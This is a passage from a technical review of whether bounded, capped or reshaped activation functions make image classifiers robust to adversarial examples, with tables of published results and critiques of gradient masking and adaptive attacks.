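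Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had broken in 2016, also saturates the last layer. When Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues attacked it through the logits in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), its accuracy on 100 images fell from 95 to 1 per cent. They also turned several warning signs into automatic checks, including one that reports a zero gradient and another that runs an unlimited attack on ten images. The checks found nothing wrong with the tests of an ordinary network (0 per cent robust accuracy) or an adversarially trained one (48 per cent). But they raised doubts about six other published defences, for which the unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten images. Those networks need more careful attacks, though they are not necessarily weak.

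*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes several ways to measure it.

### Adaptive attacks and k-Winners-Take-All

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a network is robust, so Athalye and colleagues also called for adaptive attacks. The attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, knowing how it works and obeying only the stated limits, such as the perturbation budget. Lowering the gain of saturated sigmoids is a simple example. Because one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, the defender has to show that no attack within the limits can succeed.

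By 2020 most designers of defences were testing them with their own adaptive attacks, but these were often weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied thirteen published defences and greatly reduced the accuracy of all of them. They worked out why existing attacks failed, then built the simplest attack that avoided the problem. They also checked that a higher attacker's loss meant a more successful attack, and tried methods that don't use gradients. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing.

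One of the thirteen, from *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019), replaced ReLU with k-WTA, a new activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes can alter which values it keeps. Suppose k is 1, two neurons have pre-activations of 1.00 and 0.99, and the next neuron weights their outputs by 1 and −1. k-WTA keeps only the first value, so the next neuron receives 1.00. If a perturbation raises the second value to 1.01, k-WTA keeps that value instead, and the next neuron receives −1.01. With ReLU, the next neuron's input would have changed only from 0.01 to −0.01.

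The winners pass on their values unchanged, so k-WTA has no upper limit and its slope is 1 for every winner. Any protection has to come from the jumps in its output when the set of winners changes. Xiao and colleagues intended these jumps to make the input gradient useless for an attacker while leaving the weight gradient usable for training. They proved that in a wide layer with random weights, even a small change to the input will probably change the set of winners. They also proved that if the layer is wide enough, different training examples will probably have entirely different winners, so training can adjust the weights for each example almost independently. A weight update then changes the winners for only a few examples, and the average loss stays fairly smooth.

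In practice the networks did train, though slowly when k was at most a fifth of the layer's units. In those cases Xiao and colleagues started with a larger k and reduced it in small steps, much as Nayebi and Ganguli had gradually raised their penalty.

The table compares robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 under attacks that can change each pixel by up to about 0.031. The k-WTA networks kept a tenth of the values in each layer. The first two columns give the lowest accuracy from the original tests, and the last gives the accuracy under the attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

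| Training | ReLU, original tests | k-WTA, original tests | k-WTA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate without a steady trend. The loss was roughly constant over tiny distances and then jumped to a new level, so the gradient at a point described only the small plateau around it. They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider area from 20,000 random perturbations of the image. A hundred steps with this estimate reduced accuracy almost to zero.

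A function's slope at a point may not show how its output changes over a larger range. For example, a function that rounds its input to the nearest hundredth has zero slope everywhere except at the jumps, where the slope is undefined, yet its output rises by 1 when its input does. Networks that store their numbers at very low precision have the same property. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that such networks can seem resistant to gradient attacks, and that attackers can get around this by making adversarial examples on a full-precision copy.

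To check for one of the warning signs of masking, Xiao and colleagues made adversarial examples on other networks, including separately trained copies of their own. They found that these worked less well than attacks with full access and took this as evidence against masking. But transferred examples often fail because two networks can differ greatly inside even when they share a design. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the original tests didn't include an attacker who could query the network and had all its training data. A direct attack that sees only the network's answers can be much stronger than a transferred one.

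*Fluently Lying* (2026) makes the same comparison for an object detector. It reports that transferred attacks had almost no effect while attacks with full access to the detector had a large one, and argues that this is inconsistent with gradient masking. Its case is stronger than the one for k-WTA because the results also changed steadily as the attacks grew longer, but it leaves query-based attacks and a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

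### Saturation without vanishing gradients

A flat region protects a neuron only if it is wide compared with the shift a perturbation can cause. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by ten moves a pre-activation of 2 to 20, deep into the flat part of a sigmoid. But it also multiplies the shift from any perturbation by ten, so an attacker can still cross the threshold at zero with the same change to the input.

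Fontana (2021), in *AND/OR Trade-Off in Artificial Neurons*, tried to keep the benefit of saturation while preventing this kind of growth. Fontana distinguished neurons that need nearly all of their important inputs at once, like a logical AND, from those that many different combinations of inputs can activate, like an OR. Fontana suspected that OR-like neurons make a network fragile because many small changes can add up to activate them.

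To favour AND-like neurons, Fontana rescaled each neuron's positive weights to add up to 1 and limited the total size of its negative weights to 1. An attacker who changes every input by at most ε can then shift the pre-activation by at most 2ε. For ε = 0.25, the maximum shift is 0.5, compared with 9.8 for the neuron in the earlier εmn example. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Fontana's sigmoid is eight times steeper than usual, so a shift of 0.5 has the same effect as a shift of 4 in a standard sigmoid.

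The limit on the weights also keeps the gradient from vanishing, because the pre-activation always stays between −1 and 1, where the slope of this steeper sigmoid is never below about 0.003. Fontana then added a loss term that rewarded saturation within these limits. Another term rewarded neurons whose outputs varied more on real data than on scrambled data, in which the inputs no longer occur in their usual combinations.

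The table gives accuracy on MNIST for a four-layer network.

| ε | Ordinary training, FGSM | Fontana's method, FGSM | Fontana's method, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 0.10 | 29.4% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 76.9% | 66.1% |
| 0.30 | 0.0% | 71.4% | 56.9% |

Two of the warning signs are absent here, since PGD did more damage than FGSM at every non-zero budget and accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew. The gradients were evidently of some use to the attacker, unlike those of the earlier saturated networks. However, Fontana reported no unlimited, gradient-free or adaptive attacks, so a stronger attack might lower the figures considerably. The experiment also tested all the changes together, and limiting the weights could account for much of the gain without saturation, because it directly reduces the εmn shift. Fontana called for tests with other networks, datasets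 and attacks.

### Why vanishing gradients hinder training more than attack

Saturation shrinks both the weight gradient and the input gradient, but an attacker with full access can work around this more easily than the person training the network. Training has to improve the actual network over many steps, so it needs a reasonably accurate gradient for that network. The attacker needs only a direction that raises the loss, and can find one by lowering the gain in a copy of the network, by using the logits instead of the probabilities, or by sampling nearby inputs.

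Masking can also undermine adversarial training by causing the attack used in training to miss most adversarial examples, so the network doesn't learn to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues use this to explain why some defences left adversarially trained networks less robust than adversarial training alone. With k-WTA, robust accuracy was 0.16 per cent, although the ReLU network with the same training had kept 43.6 per cent in the original tests.

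Weak gradients are therefore poor evidence of robustness, even when a theory explains them. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) proves that, under certain constraints on the weights and the perturbation, a saturated neuron stays saturated during an attack. The paper suggests that the resulting loss of gradient may explain why its language models resisted attacks better. The same loss of gradient could also make an attack miss adversarial examples, and distinguishing real robustness from a failed attack requires attacks that don't depend on the weakened gradient. Capped ReLU raises the same problem, since its slope is exactly zero above the cap.

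## Experiments that cap ReLU or change its shape

Capping ReLU tests the effect of range more directly than a saturation penalty, because the slope below the cap stays the same. Capped ReLUs already had other uses. The survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) presents them as a remedy for unstable training, and engineers use ReLU6, which is capped at 6, on low-precision hardware. As defences, moderate caps have improved robustness only slightly or inconsistently. Very low caps have improved it greatly on MNIST, but with clear signs of gradient masking.

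### ReLU6 and decaying ReLUs on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) compared six activation functions in Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. They trained each network on a mixture of ordinary images and adversarial examples made in one step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

Besides ReLU, ReLU6 and tanh, they tried a ReLU that decays. With r = max(0, z), its output is

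r / (1 + βr²)

This function starts with a slope of 1, like ReLU. It rises to a peak of 1/(2√β) at r = 1/√β, then falls back towards zero. A larger β lowers the peak.

The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and under three attacks. The attack budget ε is in pixel units on a scale of 0 to 255. Training used the one-step attack. The other two attacks take many small steps, one towards the least likely class and the other away from the correct class.

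| Function | Highest output | Ordinary images | One step, ε = 2 | Towards least likely class, ε = 2 | Same, ε = 16 | Away from correct class, ε = 2 | Same, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no limit | 77.5% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 1.6% | 28.4% | 21.0% |
| ReLU6 | 6 | 77.7% | 71.8% | 39.8% | 1.9% | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| Decaying, β = 0.001 | 15.8 | 78.0% | 74.0% | 39.9% | 1.8% | 32.9% | 24.1% |
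| Decaying, β = 0.01 | 5 | 77.4% | 73.6% | 36.2% | 1.6% | 30.0% | 20.5% |
| Decaying, β = 0.1 | 1.6 | 75.3% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 15.2% |
| Tanh | 1 | 74.5% | 63.7% | 35.8% | 0.9% | 24.5% | 20.7% |

At ε = 2, ReLU6 raised accuracy under the least-likely-class attack by almost ten points without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. At ε = 16, the gain was 0.3 points. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that activation functions like ReLU6 could serve as an additional defence against iterative attacks.

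A function's maximum value doesn't explain the pattern well. A function that peaks at 15.8 did as well as ReLU6 and better than one that peaks at 5. The function that peaks at 1.6 did best against attacks targeting the least likely class, but worse than plain ReLU against attacks that moved the prediction away from the correct class.

The attacks were also short at small budgets. Each step changed a pixel by 1, and the formula for the number of steps gives 20 at ε = 16 but only two or three at ε = 2, where the largest gain appeared. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Another adversarially trained ReLU network in the same paper almost matched ReLU6 when the attack moved away from the correct class, scoring 30.0 per cent at ε = 2 and 23.2 per cent at ε = 16. Under the least-likely-class attack it scored 29.1 per cent at ε = 2, so the ten-point gain there is probably more than chance.

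Changing ReLU's shape below zero made little difference to how often attacks transferred. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 with ELU, which equals ReLU for positive inputs but curves smoothly down to a negative limit for negative inputs. FGSM examples that fooled one ReLU network at ε = 16 also fooled a second ReLU network 56 per cent of the time and the ELU network 58 per cent.

### BReLU, a cap of 1

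In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) proposed capped ReLU, which they call BReLU, as a defence. They argued that without a cap, a small perturbation can accumulate from layer to layer until it activates the wrong units near the output. They set the cap at 1 and tested it in a plain convolutional network (CNN) and in a ResNet, which also has a shortcut that carries signals past several layers.

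The table gives accuracy on MNIST under FGSM with ε = 0.1. Each row is a network under test, and each column is the network the attacker used to make the adversarial digits.

| Network under test | Made on CNN, ReLU | Made on CNN, BReLU | Made on ResNet, ReLU | Made on ResNet, BReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, ReLU | 73.88% | 94.00% | 94.46% | 94.21% |
| CNN, BReLU | 90.16% | 87.74% | 93.65% | 93.91% |
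| ResNet, ReLU | 89.49% | 90.73% | 61.88% | 78.70% |
| ResNet, BReLU | 88.26% | 90.02% | 75.94% | 58.51% |

When the attacker had full access, the cap raised the CNN's accuracy from 73.88 to 87.74 per cent but lowered the ResNet's from 61.88 to 58.51 per cent. Every network did worst on its own adversarial digits, so one warning sign of gradient masking was absent. Zantedeschi and colleagues thought the results supported their accumulation argument and used only the CNN from then on. But if unlimited accumulation were the main cause of the errors, the cap should have raised the ResNet's accuracy too.

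They also offered a theoretical reason for the cap. For a ReLU network F, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, M, gives the bound

‖F(x + Δx) − F(x)‖ ≤ M‖Δx‖

For a BReLU network they give

‖F(x + Δx) − F(x)‖ ≤ t‖**1**‖

where **1** is a vector with a 1 for every output. With 100 outputs and a cap of 1, its Euclidean norm is 10, so the output can't move by more than 10.

This second bound doesn't contain Δx, so it is the same whether one pixel changes or the whole image is replaced. It is the distance between opposite corners of the box that holds all possible outputs, so it doesn't rule out any mistake. Any softmax classifier satisfies a similar bound, since two lists of probabilities are never more than √2 apart, yet FGSM fools such classifiers easily.

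The bound also applies only to the capped units. The logits depend on the weights that follow, and training can make those weights arbitrarily large. For a small enough perturbation, M‖Δx‖ is the lower of the two bounds, and it holds with or without the cap.

The full defence combined BReLU with Gaussian noise added to the training images, and the original results suggest that most of the gain in robustness came from the noise. Zantedeschi and colleagues enlarged FGSM perturbations until the network's answer changed, then measured them relative to the size of the image. The average perturbation needed was 0.202 for an ordinary CNN, 0.440 with noise and ReLU, and 0.471 with noise and BReLU. When both networks were trained on noise, the loss around test images was about three times steeper with BReLU than with ReLU. The noise-trained ReLU network also outperformed the noise-trained BReLU network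 in all five tests with transferred attacks on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, re-tested the defence soon afterwards. They couldn't obtain the code, so they rebuilt it from the published description and ran their own attack on it unchanged. For each of 1,000 test images, they picked a wrong class at random and looked for the smallest change that would make the model predict that class. The attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average Euclidean size of the change.

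| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| BReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian noise and BReLU | 2.58 | 0.67 |

BReLU alone made the attacker's task about 5 per cent harder on MNIST and 4 per cent harder on CIFAR-10. Once the network had trained on noise, adding BReLU made almost no difference. Zantedeschi and colleagues had promised that successful attacks would become visible, not that the network would be completely secure. However, Carlini and Wagner found the altered images no easier to spot than those made for an undefended network.

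A 14-point gain under FGSM and a 5 per cent gain in distance can both be true. FGSM relies on the slope at the original image, which becomes a poor guide to the rest of the step if some units reach their cap partway through. An iterative attack can adjust by recomputing the slope as it goes. Accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget can also rise sharply when distances grow only slightly, if many images need a perturbation of about that size to be misclassified. The two teams also trained different networks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

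### How training can undo a cap

ReLU6 and BReLU look like different degrees of restriction, but the rescaling of weights described earlier turns one into the other. For any cap t,

min(t, max(0, z)) = t × min(1, max(0, z/t))

Dividing a ReLU6 unit's incoming weights and bias by 6 allows a BReLU capped at 1 to replace the ReLU6. Multiplying the unit's outgoing weights by 6 then keeps the network's outputs the same.

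The same rescaling works for a network with a cap in every hidden layer. Raising all the caps from 0.01 to 1 leaves the function unchanged if the first layer's weights and all the hidden biases are multiplied by 100 and the output layer's weights are divided by 100. The weights between hidden layers stay the same because their inputs and required outputs both grow by a factor of 100.

Networks with caps of 0.01, 1 and 6 can therefore represent exactly the same functions, with the same adversarial examples. The cap's value can matter only through its effect on training, for instance because a penalty discourages large weights or because the starting weights suit one cap better than another.

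Initial weights are usually the same whatever the cap, and they typically give pre-activations of about 1. If the pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, 50 per cent of them lie on the sloped part of a ReLU6, 34 per cent on that of a ReLU capped at 1, and 0.4 per cent on that of a ReLU capped at 0.01. With the lowest cap, almost every unit starts either off or at its cap, where it passes back no gradient. Training could in principle undo the effect of such a cap, but too little gradient may get through for that to happen.

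### Very low caps on MNIST

In the workshop paper *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?*, Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas (2023) argue that ReLU lets many tiny perturbations grow over the hidden layers, and they recommend capping its output far below 1. They describe their work as the first to customise activation functions for robustness while limiting the damage to training, although Zantedeschi and colleagues had tested BReLU six years earlier.

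Their first experiment measured how perturbations grow. They trained a network with hidden layers of 392, 196 and 98 units on MNIST and made adversarial digits with 20 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by up to about 0.08. They then trained networks with caps between 0.01 and 100 in one hidden layer or in all three, and compared the hidden layers' outputs for clean and adversarial digits. The difference grew from layer to layer with high caps, but stayed small with low caps and dropped most sharply at the capped layer.

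Some of that drop follows from arithmetic, because a unit capped at 0.01 can't change by more than 0.01, whatever happens to the image. The rescaling identity also shows that the size of a change means little across different caps. A change of 0.01 is this unit's entire range, and later weights 100 times larger would restore its full effect. Showing that the network had become more stable would require measuring the growth against the gap between the logits. The description also suggests that the adversarial digits came from the uncapped network, in which case a capped network would probably respond less to them anyway.

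The lowest caps also caused underfitting, where the network doesn't learn even the ordinary task well. At a cap of 0.1, networks with all three layers capped were slightly less accurate than those with one capped layer. Sooksatra and colleagues attribute the underfitting to vanishing gradients and describe a trade-off between trainability and sensitivity to small perturbations.

They also tested which layer to cap. They trained networks with caps of 0.01, 0.1 or 1, then varied the cap between 0.01 and 0.15 after training, with the weights fixed. In a network with 392 units in the first layer and 196 in the second, capping the second layer at less than 0.05 gave the highest robust accuracy. With the layer sizes reversed, capping both layers usually worked best, and capping only the narrow layer usually beat capping only the wide one. They concluded that the narrowest layer is the best one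 to cap. When both layers had 784 units, capping the second worked better after training with a cap of 0.01, while capping the first worked better after training with higher caps.

The main results come from networks with two hidden layers and a cap on the second. All were trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on ordinary digits, and some then had 10 epochs of adversarial training. The FGSM and PGD attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1, while the Carlini–Wagner attack had no such limit.

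| Adversarial training | Cap | Ordinary digits | PGD | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 98.49% | 9.47% | 41.77% | 0.00% |
| None | 1 | 98.46% | 7.45% | 41.24% | 0.00% |
| None | 0.1 | 98.06% | 39.79% | 68.04% | 5.56% |
| None | 0.01 | 97.88% | 89.61% | 92.37% | 8.07% |
| FGSM | none | 98.26% | 85.12% | 91.44% | 0.19% |
| FGSM | 1 | 98.35% | 81.88% | 92.46% | 0.18% |
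| FGSM | 0.1 | 98.18% | 90.37% | 93.00% | 3.50% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 97.10% | 96.36% | 94.07% | 8.21% |
| PGD | none | 98.67% | 86.74% | 91.85% | 0.10% |
| PGD | 1 | 98.49% | 87.09% | 93.32% | 0.11% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 98.09% | 92.85% | 92.64% | 3.62% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 96.55% | 95.43% | 89.21% | 8.00% |

Without adversarial training, a cap of 0.01 raised accuracy under PGD from 9.47 to 89.61 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by only 0.6 points. A cap of 1 gave no improvement, which agrees with the re-test of BReLU.

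### Gradient masking in the low-cap results

The paper contains several warning signs of gradient masking, so the cap of 0.01 may not protect the network, though it would be a remarkably easy defence if it did.

Sooksatra and colleagues computed a sensitivity score for each pixel by multiplying the slope of the correct class's logit by the summed slopes of the other logits, keeping only positive values. For one image of a 5, the scores added up to 26.194 with ordinary ReLU and 7.439 with a cap of 1. With caps of 0.1 and 0.01, the sum was 0.0, and the slopes appear to be exactly zero. This is probably because the hidden units had saturated and the input gradient had vanished, although Sooksatra and colleagues read it as evidence of robustness. Because the score uses logits, a saturated softmax can't be the cause, and an attacker couldn't solve the problem by switching to a loss based on logits.

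With a cap of 0.01, the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on 8.07 per cent of digits, even though it ran for up to 10,000 iterations and had no limit on how much it could change an image. Sooksatra and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen cap would make a classifier robust against this attack, but no accurate classifier can resist changes of unlimited size. They don't report how large the successful changes were, which would have been more useful than the failure rate.

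In three rows of the table, all with low caps and adversarial training, PGD reduced accuracy less than FGSM did. The clearest case is the cap of 0.01 with PGD training, where accuracy was 89.21 per cent under FGSM and 95.43 per cent under PGD. PGD's settings may have contributed, because its ten steps of 0.01 could change a pixel by the full budget of 0.1 only if every step moved it in the same direction. But the same settings worked well on the ordinary ReLU network, where accuracy was 41.77 per cent under FGSM and 9.47 per cent under PGD.

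Sooksatra and colleagues also ran an experiment that counted gradient masking as robustness. They ran PGD until the gradient became zero and measured the distance from the original digit. They scored a shorter distance as more robust, because gradient attacks stop working once the gradient is zero. The results matched their rankings by robust accuracy, which they took as confirmation. Gradient masking would produce the same match, since PGD fails most often on networks where the gradient disappears soonest.

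The attack can miss an adversarial example when a unit is capped. Suppose a unit has a cap of 0.01 and a pre-activation of 2, so it outputs 0.01 and has a slope of zero. Lowering the pre-activation by 1.5 doesn't change the output, but lowering it by 2 turns the unit off. A perturbation within the budget may be able to do this, but the unit provides no gradient for the attack to follow. An ordinary ReLU would have a slope of 1 at the same pre-activation, so the attack could follow the gradient to that perturbation.

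An attacker could compute the gradient on a copy of the network with a higher cap, much as Brendel and Bethge did by lowering the gain of saturated sigmoids, or use an attack that needs no gradient. Sooksatra and colleagues report neither test, so 89.61 per cent is an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy, which could be far lower. Some of the improvement may still be real, because small changes to the input of a unit far above its cap don't change its output.

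They acknowledge that the flat region above the cap causes vanishing gradients in large networks, and that their method is limited to small datasets such as MNIST. They expect convolutional layers to be less affected than dense ones, but did not test this.

### Tent activations and open space risk

A capped unit stays at its maximum however far its pre-activation rises. Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, proposed a unit that returns to zero:

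max(0, δ − |z|)

The tent function's graph is a triangle of height δ centred on z = 0, and its output is 0 below −δ and above δ. With δ = 1, a unit outputs 1 at z = 0, 0.5 at z = 0.5 and 0 at z = 5.

The idea comes from research on recognising unfamiliar inputs. Open space is the set of points farther than a chosen distance r from every training example. The open space risk of a recognition function f compares how much f responds there with how much it responds near the data:

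open space risk = (total of f over open space) / (total of f over a ball that contains the data)

Rozsa and Boult treat each neuron as a classifier that recognises something whenever its output is positive. They measure its risk by its total response over open space, the region far from the training data. A ReLU's risk is infinite because its output keeps rising. Sigmoid, tanh and capped ReLU also have infinite risk, because they stay near their maximum over an infinite range. A tent activation has finite risk, since the total area under it is only δ². By this measure, capping a unit's output isn't enough unless the output also drops to zero far from the training data.

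Open space risk describes unfamiliar inputs better than adversarial ones. An adversarial image lies close to an ordinary image, so it would normally fall outside open space. Rozsa and Boult count it as open space because it is far from the training examples of the class that the network wrongly chooses, but their definition uses the distance to any training example. They also concede that a real network's risk is finite, because its inputs and weights are finite. Where a tent activation is nonzero, its slope is 1 or −1, so it passes on a small perturbation as fully as an active ReLU does.

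A ReLU network can even build tents for itself, since

max(0, z + δ) − 2 max(0, z) + max(0, z − δ) = max(0, δ − |z|)

As with caps, the new unit changes where training starts more than what the network can represent.

Rozsa and Boult placed batch normalisation before every tent activation to keep the pre-activations in range, let the network learn δ, and added a penalty that pushes δ down. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, with ε = 0.3 for FGSM and PGD. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack in this table search for a small Euclidean change and have no fixed budget. For the last column, Rozsa and Boult made the adversarial digits on an ordinary ReLU network.

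| Network | Ordinary digits | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 99.50% | 11.82% | 0.39% | 7.49% | 5.82% | not applicable |
| ReLU, PGD training | 99.36% | 96.13% | 91.46% | 2.09% | 85.17% | 97.86% |
| Tents, no penalty | 99.29% | 68.13% | 2.39% | 11.78% | 41.25% | 70.23% |
| Tents, penalty 0.12 | 99.20% | 87.56% | 88.37% | 92.92% | 95.81% | 73.90% |

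Averaged over six attacks, the network with narrow tents scored 91.8 per cent and the adversarially trained one 76.8 per cent. Rozsa and Boult presented this as a new state of the art. The whole difference comes from DeepFool. Without it, the averages are 91.6 per cent for tents and 91.8 per cent for adversarial training. DeepFool has no limit on how much it can change an input, so we can conclude little from its success against the adversarially trained network without knowing how large the changes were.

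Three results for tent networks are warning signs of gradient masking. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack left the network with 92.92 and 95.81 per cent accuracy, although neither had a limit on perturbation size. Transferred FGSM examples reduced accuracy to 73.90 per cent, while FGSM with full access to the network reduced it only to 87.56 per cent. Wide tents, unlike narrow ones, gave almost no protection against PGD. If pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, 68 per cent of them lie on the slopes of a tent with δ = 1, where the gradient is non-zero, but only 8 per cent do when δ = 0.1.

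On CIFAR-10, a large network with narrow tent activations had 85.27 per cent accuracy on ordinary images and 84.63 per cent under PGD with ε = 0.032, while the adversarially trained network had 51.56 per cent under PGD. Because PGD lowered the tent network's accuracy by less than one point, it probably failed to find effective perturbations. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 23.65 per cent. Rozsa and Boult show examples in which this attack had to make quite visible changes, so tents may provide some real protection, but they don't report the average size of the changes.

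No one appears to have published a re-test of tent activations with attacks designed for them. There is reason for caution, because *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) notes that stronger attacks later broke almost all other defences. The paper treats only adversarial training, provable certification and randomised smoothing (which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of the input) as established approaches.

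Researchers have also tried JumpReLU, which outputs zero when its input z is at or below a positive threshold and outputs z otherwise. This removes small responses but sets no upper limit, and the sudden jump at the threshold can make gradients unreliable.

### Bounded logits

A designer can bound the logits instead of the hidden units. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, so training keeps pushing toward larger logits. In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) tested whether a bounded function just before the softmax would improve robustness to adversarial inputs.

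The obvious function for bounding the logits is γ·tanh(z), where γ sets the limit and z is the pre-logit, the score that enters the function. It did not make networks robust, and Kanai and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why. Tanh approaches its limit but never reaches it, so a larger pre-logit always lowers the loss. If the network can fit any scores to its training data, the pre-logits that minimize the loss are infinite. The logits stay small, but the function that computes the pre-logits can still become as steep as before. In their experiments, networks with small logits remained vulnerable when the pre-logits were large.

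Their alternative, the bounded logit function (BLF), resembles tanh but overshoots. With σ for the sigmoid, it is

g(z) = 2[zσ(z) + σ(z) − zσ(z)²] − 1

The function rises to about 1.2 at z ≈ 2.4 and then falls back towards 1, with a matching minimum of about −1.2 at z ≈ −2.4. The best pre-logit for the correct class is therefore 2.4, and a larger value raises the loss. With ten classes and γ = 1, the logits can differ by at most 2.4, so the top probability can't exceed 55 per cent. If γ were learned, training would increase it, and in the paper's tests a learned γ removed the benefit.

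The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Square Attack uses random search, and SPSA estimates gradients from the network's outputs. AutoPGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its targeted version aims for particular wrong classes and uses a ratio of logit differences as its loss, which doesn't shrink when all the logits shrink.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, BLF | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, BLF |
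|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 53.8% |
| SPSA | 0.3% | 23.4% | 56.6% | 58.7% |
| AutoPGD | 0.0% | 3.8% | 48.6% | 51.5% |
| Targeted AutoPGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 46.2% |

With ordinary training, BLF kept 31.7 per cent accuracy under an attack that uses no gradients, a test that often exposes gradient masking, but the targeted attack reduced accuracy to zero. Surviving one gradient-free attack is therefore weak evidence against gradient masking, since that attack may be too weak. With adversarial training, BLF improved accuracy under untargeted AutoPGD by about three points but made no real difference under the targeted attack. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.15, BLF gave some benefit even without adversarial training. In the larger of two networks, accuracy under targeted AutoPGD rose from 27.7 to 38.6 per cent.

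In the adversarially trained ResNet-18, BLF reduced an average measure of how much the convolutional layers can amplify a change, based on the max norm, from 17.1 to 4.4, but robust accuracy under the targeted attack hardly changed. Smaller logits reduce the margins as well as the slopes, so they do not necessarily make a network more robust.

### Steeper units that were harder to fool

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, found that units that grow faster than ReLU made a network less fragile on MNIST, which suggests that unlimited range alone is not enough to make a network fragile. Their model compares an image with 2,000 learned patterns. It raises each positive match to the power n, sets negative matches to zero, and combines the results into a score for each digit. This is closely related to a network with one hidden layer whose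 activation function is max(0, z) raised to the power n − 1. The case n = 2 corresponds to ReLU, while n = 30 gives a function whose value and slope are both unbounded.

The models had similar error rates on ordinary digits, from 1.44 to 1.80 per cent. Krotov and Hopfield attacked a model by changing a digit step by step towards the class it ranked second, until the digit just crossed the class boundary. The model with n = 30 correctly classified 97 per cent of the altered digits that the models with n = 2 and n = 3 misclassified.

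Raising ReLU's output to a high power stops small responses from adding up. Suppose one unit has a pre-activation of 1, and an attacker raises 100 others from 0 to 0.1. With ReLU, the 100 units together contribute 10, ten times as much as the first. With a power of 29, they contribute almost nothing, while the first still contributes 1. To change the answer, the attacker has to make another stored pattern match nearly as well as the original one, which means drawing part of another digit. The patterns learned at low powers are fragments useful for several digits, while most of those learned at high powers look like whole digits.

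Every model still misclassified its own adversarial examples, because they were constructed to fool it. But at n = 2 and n = 3 these looked like the original digit with some speckled noise, while at n = 30 they looked like a blend of two digits. Krotov and Hopfield also started from pure noise and adjusted it until a model classified it as a digit. This produced meaningless speckle for models with low n and recognisable digits for the model with n = 30. The models with n = 20 and n = 30 classified the speckle with only about 10 per cent confidence, which is no better than a guess among ten classes.

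The 97 per cent figure covers only transferred examples. Krotov and Hopfield judged the models' own adversarial examples by eye and didn't report the size of the changes or accuracy at a fixed budget. They also replaced ReLU with steeper polynomials in ordinary networks. This improved resistance to attacks, but not to the level of the full memory model, so they concluded that the swap alone isn't enough. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) likewise cautions that the result doesn't extend to arbitrary networks with such activations. The result is still a counterexample to the claim that a higher or steeper unit must make a network easier to fool.

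Networks can also learn the shape of their activation functions during training. *SPLASH* (Tavakoli and Agostinelli, 2020) used learned functions that bend at several points on either side of zero, and reported that they made four common architectures up to 31 per cent more robust than ReLU did. A learned shape can change range, slope and smoothness at the same time, so such a gain can't be attributed to any one of them. *RCR-AF* (2025) proposes a smooth unit with adjustable limits on the network's complexity, and measures its gains in robustness after adversarial training and under AutoAttack.

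## Experiments that combine activation choice with adversarial training

Most of the networks with capped or reshaped units were tested without adversarial training, which makes their results hard to interpret. Without it, an ordinary ReLU network keeps almost no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (0.0 per cent in the k-WTA tests). If a network with a new unit does well against the same attack, either it is robust or the attack is missing adversarial inputs that exist. So far, the attack has usually been at fault. After adversarial training, a ReLU network keeps 40 to 60 per cent, depending on its size and training data, and experiments can then measure how many points another activation function adds. Adversarial training also lowers the channel activations that attacks produce, which is some of what designers expected a cap to do.

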